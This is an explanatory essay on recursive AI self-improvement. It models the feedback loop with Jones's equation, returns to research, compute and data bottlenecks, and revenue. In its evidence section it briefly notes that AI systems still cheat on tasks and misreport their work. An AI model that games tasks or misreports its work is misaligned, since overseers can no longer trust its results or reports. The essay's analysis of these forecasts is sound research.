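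The second part of the loop makes this workforce grow. According to research that Chan and colleagues cite, the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Better chips account for part of that fall, so software alone would lower the price more slowly. If software alone did match those rates, the same chips could run 100 times as many researchers after between eight months and a little over two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that factor.

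This is growth in labour, not in intelligence. If a software improvement halves the cost of running an automated researcher, a company with a million copies can run two million, but none of them is any smarter. Ord therefore calls it a "labour explosion". He treats it as something like a lower bound, because the same workforce could also try to make its successors smarter. Counting copies avoids the problem of measuring intelligence, but a huge number of mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would have.

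### How strong is the evidence?

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. It is strongest for the claim that AI can do AI research. In 2023 the best systems could complete research tasks that took an expert seconds, and today's best systems can complete some that take hours or days. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, although only for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. Systems still cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

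There is much less evidence about what would happen after full automation. In the main calculation, progress reaches ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. This assumes that research stays as productive as it has been and that nothing else slows progress. The calculation uses estimates from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90% credible interval includes values at which progress would slow down instead.

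Those estimates also come from a period when computing power grew very quickly. If extra chips made some of the software advances possible, the figures overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, so the true figure could be higher.

In September 2026, before METR's November assessment of Anthropic, Chan and colleagues concluded that a software-driven explosion is possible, that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to start one, and that newer systems were probably getting close. They had no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop.

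### Fast and slow loops

AI can also contribute to its own progress through better chips, more chips and more money. These feedback loops differ mainly in how long each cycle takes.

The software loop is the fastest, because a company can almost immediately start using a better model to help develop the next one. The main training run can still take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of that wait by training an existing model further, but nobody knows how much a model can improve this way.

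In the chip-design loop, AI helps engineers design better chips, which then run better AI. Long before modern AI, engineers were already using computers to design the next generation of computers. This did not cause an explosion, partly because people still did most of the work, which limited how much the whole project could speed up. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may differ from earlier feedback loops because AI could take over nearly all the work. But even if AI designs a chip quickly, the design improves nothing until a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them.

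Making more chips is slower still, because it requires new factories, which take years to build. AI could eventually speed this up by improving the robots that build factories and make chips.

In the revenue loop, better AI earns more money from customers, which pays for more chips and researchers to improve the AI further. Yudkowsky counts an AI system that earns money to buy more server time as improving itself. Cunningham and colleagues would not call the revenue loop self-sustaining acceleration, because their definition excludes growth in training compute. The company would still get better models, but it would depend on customers to keep paying and on factories to keep supplying chips.

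The slower loops could still matter. A surge in software progress might stop once researchers have found most of the improvements that a given number of chips allows. More or better chips would then let it continue.

### Is intelligence the kind of thing that can explode?

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, thinks the argument misunderstands intelligence. In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argues that intelligence is always tied to a particular body, environment and culture. In his view, a human brain cannot design anything smarter than itself on its own, but civilisation might over many generations, because most of what people call intelligence is in their books, tools and institutions. Giving one machine a better brain would therefore achieve little, because its surroundings would soon limit what it could do.

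This objection is strong against the lone seed AI of 2001 but weaker against an automated workforce. Millions of AI researchers inside a company would share its code, its records of past experiments and one another's results, so the system being improved would be more like a small civilisation than a single brain. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single general ability. Chalmers restates it for any ability that helps a system create successors with more of that ability, such as programming. If programming ability grows explosively, so will any other ability that reliably improves with it.

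Chollet's point still matters for fields other than AI research. An automated researcher can test a change to a training program and see the result quickly, but a biologist may have to wait months for the result of an experiment. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research long before it helped much with medicine.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the growth assumptions instead. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he describes the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate and that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. He argues that sustained acceleration would be extraordinary, so the claim needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also argues that ideas in most fields get harder to find, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. In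 his view, neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough reason to expect AI to be an exception.

Thorstad is right about the philosophical arguments, since an example about Turing cannot establish a growth rate. The best reply is that AI progress could still speed up as ideas get harder to find, because every gain in efficiency would add automated researchers, which discoveries in most fields do not do. Progress speeds up if those gains outpace the rising difficulty, and only measurements can show whether they do. Chan and colleagues also claim less than the hypothesis Thorstad rejects, because years of progress could fit into months without a lasting explosion in general intelligence.

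A more recent objection concerns whether AI systems can improve themselves without outside input. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) responds to the excitement that followed METR's assessment. Salvaggio accepts that models have improved a great deal at coding and mathematics, but attributes much of this to training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Something still has to supply the check and decide when to change it. He argues that without varied input from outside, a self-improving system would repeat and distort the same signal, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Running many copies of one model does not help much, because they all have the same training.

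He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but they did not respond to feedback or give up approaches that had plainly failed.

Yudkowsky answered part of this objection in 2013. He used "self-improvement" broadly enough to cover a population of AI systems that write new ones or build better chip factories, and he warned against definitions so narrow that they exclude a process with the same effects. On this view, where the "self" ends doesn't matter as long as the whole process keeps producing more capable AI. AI research is also not a closed system, because the results of experiments depend on what happens on the chips. If an agent tests a bad change to a training method, the change can fail even if every copy of the model rated it highly.

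That reply works for questions with a measurable answer, such as whether a new method needs less computation. It works less well for deciding which questions to ask or when to abandon a line of research, and the agents in the experiment failed at these decisions. If people have to keep making them, adding copies alone cannot expand the research workforce, because each new copy gives the same few people more work to direct.

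## When is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Once AI does most of the research, progress keeps speeding up only if each improvement adds research capacity faster than it makes the next improvement harder to find. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model that combines both effects in one equation, to explain why rich countries had employed more and more researchers without growing any faster. Other economists have since adapted it to AI.

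### Jones's equation

The equation gives the growth rate *g* of a technology. For AI, the technology is algorithmic efficiency, *A*:

$$g = \delta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

*R* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes efficiency grow twice as fast. Jones expected λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number raises the growth rate by only 41%.

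The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, every doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises. When β is positive, a company's progress will therefore slow down unless it keeps hiring.

Automated researchers change the outcome because their number grows with *A*, even if the company buys no more chips. Ord expresses this by making research labour equal to compute multiplied by efficiency. With *c* for the fixed amount of compute, *R* becomes *cA*, and the equation turns into

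$$g = \delta\, c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

As efficiency improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The substitution assumes that the compute needed to run a model falls at the same rate as the compute needed to train one, and that people no longer limit the research.

### Ten doublings of efficiency

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power λ − β. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

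| λ − β | First doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 6 months | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.1 | 6 months | 11.2 months | 84 months |

After ten doublings, efficiency is 1,024 times its starting level in all three cases. In the first case, the next ten take about 22 months and the ten after that about 11. The doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total:

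$$6\left(1 + 2^{-0.1} + 2^{-0.2} + \dots\right) = \frac{6}{1 - 2^{-0.1}} \approx 90 \text{ months}$$

Under the equation, efficiency becomes infinite after seven and a half years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, because something the equation leaves out would stop the growth first. Even the best possible algorithm needs some computation to do a task, so efficiency is limited. In the example, the sixtieth doubling would also take only three days, far too little time to train and test a large model. By then efficiency would be about a billion billion times its starting level, so the equation could stop holding long before that point and still have described an enormous change.

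Acceleration can also be mild at first. In the first row of the table, the pace of progress only doubles after a thousandfold gain in efficiency. An observer with two years of noisy data could easily mistake that row for the second.

Whether progress accelerates is also separate from how fast it is. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson first argue that a large automated workforce would immediately make progress much faster, then ask whether it would keep accelerating. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the loop with a fixed amount of compute for experiments and treats the initial speed-up as a separate parameter. If full automation made research ten times as fast, the first doubling in the example would take 18 days. Even in the fading case, the first ten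 doublings would then take little more than eight months.

### What past research suggests

Researchers often combine the two exponents into a single number, the return to research, *r*. A LessWrong post, *the ai explosion might never happen*, quotes the definition that each doubling of cumulative research inputs doubles the output *r* times. In Jones's equation, if growth is steady,

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

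so the condition that λ exceeds β is the same as *r* being greater than 1. If a company triples its research effort every year and its algorithms also become three times as efficient every year, *r* is exactly 1.

We can infer the ratio of λ to β, *r*, from past growth rates, but not either number separately. The speed of an explosion depends on the individual values as well as the ratio. Ten doublings take 45 months if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, but 35 months if λ is 1 and β is 0.8, even though *r* is 1.25 in both cases.

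In most industries, β is clearly positive. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists showed this for fields from farming to semiconductors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In their best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI, including Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson, also find that past discoveries alone do not produce acceleration. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of AI research and concluded that ideas in that field, too, are probably getting harder to find.

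None of this rules out an explosion, because β can be positive and still smaller than λ. The estimates for AI do not settle which is larger. Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. They also cite evidence that the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort as a whole triples every year, the efficiency estimates imply very different returns:

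| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Ho and colleagues, main training stage only | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, whole development process | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Ho, whole development process | 10-fold | 2.10 |

The range includes values at which progress would fade quickly and values at which it would explode. The higher estimates could be right, since they include improvements that developers make after the main training stage. But the estimates also cover different periods, and research effort may not have tripled every year in all of them.

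Poor data on research effort adds to the uncertainty. Published staff numbers mix researchers with salespeople, and companies do not disclose how much they spend running AI for their own research. Outsiders have only rough estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024. If research effort had only doubled every year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency would imply an *r* of about 1.6 instead of 1.

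Some forecasts assume that extra researchers help a great deal. Naam points out in his October 2026 post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that Chan and colleagues assume the rate of software improvement is multiplied by about 2.6 when research labour doubles. This corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, above the maximum of 1 in Jones's model, and means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. A high λ does not guarantee an explosion, because β could also be high, but it makes both an explosion and a fade happen faster.

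### How much does each new model have to help?

The simple model assumes that research effort grows in exact proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and follow an improvement around the loop, from algorithms to capability to research effort and back. Progress in their model is self-sustaining if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The last term is the response of capability *C* to algorithmic efficiency, and the middle term is the response of research effort to capability. If *r* is 1.5 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability enough to add 0.8% to research effort, the extra effort eventually yields another 1.2% of efficiency, which is more than the initial gain. In the simple model the last two terms multiply to exactly 1, so the condition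 reduces to the earlier one, that *r* must exceed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because the index has no natural zero, they define *C* as *e* to the power of the score, so a one-point rise multiplies *C* by *e* anywhere on the scale. In Epoch's data, scores rise by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, or about 6.5 points when it grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by as much as doubling compute, which makes the last term 6.5.

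For *r* they use 1, from a threefold annual growth in both efficiency and research effort. The threshold for the middle term is therefore

$$\varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

In other words, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They give the example of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

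Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

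$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9% per point, a little over half of what the condition requires. To reach the threshold over the whole period, the gain would have had to be almost twelvefold. (The 15% is a continuous rate, so it compounds to more than sixteen separate steps of 15% would.)

Even the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. Helping people work faster also raises total research effort by less than it raises their productivity, because research needs chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort responds to each input according to its share of costs, a fourfold gain in human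 productivity comes to only about 3% per point.

The calculation can also be checked without relying on what engineers say about themselves. If AI researchers contribute in proportion to their share of the research budget, the middle term equals that share multiplied by the value of an extra index point. Older research by Epoch implies that one point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. At the top of that range, a company would need to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. At the bottom, even the entire budget would be slightly too little. Companies have not published this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares spent on people and experiments.

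Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless expect the middle term to keep rising. For research, GPT-5 was a much bigger improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-2 was over GPT-1, since neither of the early models was much use to a researcher. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, presumably because its researchers found the assistants useful enough to justify the compute.

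A rising term makes the 9% average hard to interpret. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points brought no gain and the last eight brought the entire fourfold gain. The average would still be 9%, but productivity would have risen by 17% per point over the last eight, which is above the threshold. The calculation therefore shows only that the loop was too weak on average over all 16 points.

The threshold is just as uncertain. With an *r* of 2.1, the highest value in the table, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be strong enough if the engineers were right about their fourfold gain. With the lowest value, 0.37, it rises to about 42%. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop, and say they cannot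 rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Passing the threshold would not guarantee such an acceleration, because the terms can fall again if AI speeds up only some parts of research.

### What the November evidence would change

The calibration dates from September 2026. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. This affects the middle term most directly, because it suggests recent models have added more to research effort than the average since early 2025 implies.

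It also affects *r*, though less obviously. METR attributed none of the speed-up to faster growth in training compute, so it must have come from algorithms and data. Suppose capability had been rising because efficiency tripled and training compute grew 4.5-fold every year. Doubling that pace with the same growth in compute would require efficiency to rise about 40-fold a year. But *r* also depends on research effort, which may have grown much faster too. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports a comment by Seb Krier of Google DeepMind that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on compute that is growing even faster than capability. METR's finding does not rule this out, because compute for experiments counts as research effort and training compute does not.

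The new evidence makes the method less reliable, because dividing one growth rate by the other gives *r* only while efficiency grows steadily. If the pace of progress has doubled within a year, analysts need a series of measurements over time instead of a single ratio. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that come from AI, and their research spending on staff, experiments and AI.

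### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, was more sceptical. In September 2026 he calculated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' main figures imply about 1.8 times. With their 15% threshold, Naam's range would correspond to a gain of 1.5% to 3% per index point. The lower estimate above, which allows for the cost of chips, is at the top of that range.

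Naam assumes that returns diminish at every step from research to capability and that full automation would not change this. His calculation uses current data and covers only the software loop, not hardware or investment. In his October post, he calls the result tentative and says he would update it as the data change.

Part of his evidence is that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship held generally, doubling AI use would increase the number of experiments by only 7%. The comparison probably understates AI's contribution, because some of the extra tokens may have gone into designing better experiments or analysing them more carefully. Still, it shows that a large increase in AI use can produce a much smaller increase in research.

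Naam also argues that the benefit of adding AI researchers may not follow a power law, as it does in Jones's equation. In the experiments he reviewed, more agents solved many problems faster but were much less help with harder ones. There, each doubling in the number of agents added about the same gain as the last or a smaller one. If research works like that, the loop can speed up for a while and then fade. Suppose that every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which adds a tenth of the original output, and makes further progress 5% harder. The pace of progress after *n* doublings, compared with the start, is then

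$$\frac{1 + 0.1\,n}{1.05^{\,n}}$$

Progress is 23% faster than at the start after 10 doublings, 13% faster after 20, and 7% slower after 30. Under a power law with λ above β, progress would have accelerated throughout.

Much AI research consists of separate questions, such as which of a thousand small changes to a training method helps. Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of agents. His argument is strongest for research that depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs. It also only addresses the effect of adding researchers. If each new model is smarter than the last, the quality of research can rise even when extra copies add little.

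### How short can each cycle become?

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately helped to make the next one. Ord argues that this makes an infinite explosion look easier than it is. In practice, AI has to design, train and test an improvement before benefiting from it. He calls this delay the generation time and proves that capability can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

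If each generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite period, and capability would become infinite even if each one added only one point to it. If the generations instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on, their total time grows without limit. The first ten take 35 months, the first hundred 62 and the first thousand 90. Capability then never becomes infinite in finite time, however much each generation adds.

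Progress can still accelerate enormously. If every generation takes the same time but improves on the last by a larger percentage, growth is superexponential, but capability never becomes infinite on any particular date. Ord considers this the default once a model includes the length of the cycle. Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of an approaching infinity. For example, if capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would still be finite at every future date.

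He thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall to almost nothing. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system. Training a new model takes months, and developing new chipmaking machines can take decades. In the earlier example with λ − β at 0.1, the eleventh doubling takes three months, about as long as a main training run can take now. To stay on the curve after that, a company would have to shorten its training runs or get more than one doubling from each.

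Ord therefore expects an explosion to have several phases. Growth starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can achieve. It speeds up as AI takes over the work and shortens each cycle, then settles at a much faster exponential rate when the cycles can't get any shorter. Finally, it levels off as the software approaches some limit. That limit might be set by present chips, neural networks or training data, and could be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

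An infinite value would not be remarkable on some measures of capability. METR's time horizon, for example, would become infinite if a model never failed at the kind of task METR tests, but the model might still be poor at other kinds of work. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, because these times directly affect how an explosion would unfold.

### When revenue buys compute

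All these calculations hold the supply of chips fixed, so they leave out the revenue loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker. If the chip earned $20 an hour, each hour of work would pay for ten hours of chip time. The profit would shrink as more chips competed for the same work, but while it remained high, companies would have a strong incentive to build as many chips as they could.

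Cunningham and colleagues add this loop in an extended version of their model, which counts growth in compute if AI's earnings pay for it. The contributions add up, so acceleration is possible even if no single loop is strong enough. In simplified form, the condition is

$$\text{software loop} + \text{revenue} \rightarrow \text{training} + \text{revenue} \rightarrow \text{research} > 1$$

The first term is the product of the three terms in the earlier condition. The second covers revenue spent on training compute and data, and the third covers revenue spent on experiments and AI researchers.

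Nobody has a good estimate of the revenue terms, but published figures allow a rough illustration. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year, with exceptions such as Anthropic. Scores on the Epoch index rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so revenue grew by about 11% per point. If better models caused all the growth, and companies expanded their training compute in proportion to revenue, the second term would be about 0.11 × 6.5, or 0.72. The software loop contributes 0.56 if each point raises research productivity by 9%, and 0.19 if it raises it by 3%. The table leaves out the third term and the data that revenue buys.

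| Share of revenue growth due to better models | Total with 9% per point | Total with 3% per point |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| Half | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Some of the totals are above 1 and others are below it, so the two loops together might be strong enough even if the software loop alone is too weak, but they could also be far too weak. Revenue also grows for other reasons, such as advertising and customers gradually adopting a new product. Much of the money companies spend on chips comes from investors, who respond to what they expect models to earn later. A large increase in demand could also make chips more expensive, so twice the revenue would buy less than twice the compute.

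The revenue loop already works for individual companies, but there is little sign of it in the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, respondents expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. An AI company can grow much faster than its customers for a while by taking a larger share of their spending, but eventually its revenue can grow quickly only if the economy does too.

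## What could hold the loop back?

Each link in the loop has a fixed strength in the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, but a link can weaken when research runs short of something AI cannot supply, such as human judgement, chips for experiments, training data or time. METR's November assessment of Anthropic found no major bottleneck over the next year, but a shortage may take longer to appear.

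### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Suppose a research project takes twelve months, six for writing code and six for everything else. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the coding takes two weeks and the project takes six and a half months. Half the work has become 12 times faster, but the whole has become only 1.85 times faster. The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

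$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

*S* is the overall speed-up, *p* is the share of the original time spent on tasks AI now helps with, and *s* is how many times as fast those tasks have become. Even instant coding would only double the pace of this project. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work.

Amdahl's law treats the mix of research work as fixed, but people tend to do more of whatever has become easier. If code takes almost no effort to write, a researcher can test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which one to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this by letting research tasks partly substitute for one another and letting people move to the tasks that AI cannot do. With half of the tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, research output rises about 5.9-fold, compared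 with twofold under Amdahl's law. With 90% automated, it rises about 370-fold, compared with tenfold. These are upper limits, and a company would need an enormous amount of AI labour to get near them.

An explosion in this model requires two kinds of progress. AI has to learn new tasks, or the tasks still done by humans will hold back the rest. It also has to run on less compute, or the company will have to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own return to research, and both returns must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for learning new tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulated cases. That share is zero in the fifth of cases where efficiency improves most slowly and 85% in the fifth where it improves fastest.

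On these figures, the tasks AI cannot do are a smaller obstacle than the cost of running it. But the estimate for new tasks depends on METR's time horizon, which judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Deciding to abandon a line of research may take a person ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. The model also assumes that the share of human-only tasks keeps shrinking at a steady rate as AI improves, which rules out the possibility that some tasks stay beyond AI's reach. And it leaves out the compute that companies need for training and experiments.

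### Chips for experiments

A million automated researchers would want to run a great many experiments, all on the same chips. How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input can easily replace another. With equal weights on experimental compute *K* and research labour *L*, the usual formula for research effort *F* is

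$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* times *L*. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| σ | Labour multiplied by 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.83 | 10-fold | 32-fold |
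| 1 | 32-fold | No limit |
| 2 | 266-fold | No limit |

When σ is below 1, compute sets a ceiling on research effort, so an explosion that depends on adding labour must eventually fade. But the ceiling can be high. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a case equivalent to the 0.83 row, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster.

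Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to researchers, then one can easily be substituted for the other. Compute became much cheaper over this period and the companies used much more of it, so the resulting estimate of σ was high, at 2.58.

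They then repeated the calculation, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of a frontier model that the compute could run. Frontier models had grown so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The new estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

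So the same 27 company-years of data suggest either that compute is hardly a bottleneck or that it is an almost complete one, and they are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the lower estimate. The higher estimate is fragile too, because pricing compute another way cuts it from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe that result as qualitatively similar, although it falls on the other side of 1. The difference may matter less in practice than in theory, since with equal weights a σ of 0.89 gives a ceiling of roughly 300-fold.

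Even a σ of exactly 1 can stop an explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If only labour grows, the return to research *r* therefore falls to a third of its usual value. This lowers their central estimates for three areas of AI research from between about 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, below the threshold of 1.

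The main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow together, σ stops mattering, and the condition for an explosion is again that *r* exceeds 1. This argument works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same difficulty. It fails if each experiment must use a fixed fraction of the compute in a frontier training run, because a company with a fixed number of chips then can't run more experiments, however good its software becomes.

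Ho and Whitfill therefore want researchers to test the question directly. A company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful ideas each team finds. It could also check how many algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies can afford the largest of these tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting much more cheaply, by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

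### Algorithms that need scale

Training compute could also limit progress if the best algorithms help only in very large models. Anson Ho and other researchers estimated that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later looked for the sources of that gain by training small models with older components in place of modern ones and measuring how much extra compute each model needed. Most components saved less than half of the compute, and together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

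Most of the rest seems to come from changes whose value grows with scale. The biggest is the switch to the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can explain a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The 2017 switch accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data for 3.7, and everything else they studied for only about 2.6.

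The extrapolation is very long, since the largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. But the main finding, that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, appears within the range tested.

If it holds more widely, past efficiency gains say less about what automated researchers could achieve with fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

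$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds no capability until the company has more compute.

They reply that companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because the companies were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for anything else. A company with fixed compute would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

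Small experiments can also mislead researchers about how to balance model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for how much of each to use, based partly on small models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the rule called for too little data. The error did little harm at the sizes OpenAI had tested, but it did more harm as models got bigger. A million automated researchers working with small models could make many mistakes of this kind without noticing.

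### If compute grows more slowly

So far, growth in compute has hidden many of these limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the world's supply of AI chips kept growing at its recent rate of about 3.3-fold a year, it would be 36 times as large in three years. Even if chips then used half as much energy per calculation, they would need 18 times as much electricity.

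Money may run short as well. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies are already spending more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Spending can't keep multiplying from that level for many years unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

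Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold, which by a rough calculation corresponds to about 17 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year and efficiency still grows threefold, the gain drops to about 10 points. Efficiency would have to grow ninefold a year to make up the difference, so automated research would have to become much more productive just to keep progress at its old pace. If some algorithms only help at larger scales, slower growth in compute would also slow the growth in efficiency.

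### Data

Models have learned mostly from text that people had already written. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts can write new examples, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system more capable than they are.

Developers get around this by having models generate their own training data. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the successful ones. This has worked well in mathematics and programming, and it should also suit much of AI research.

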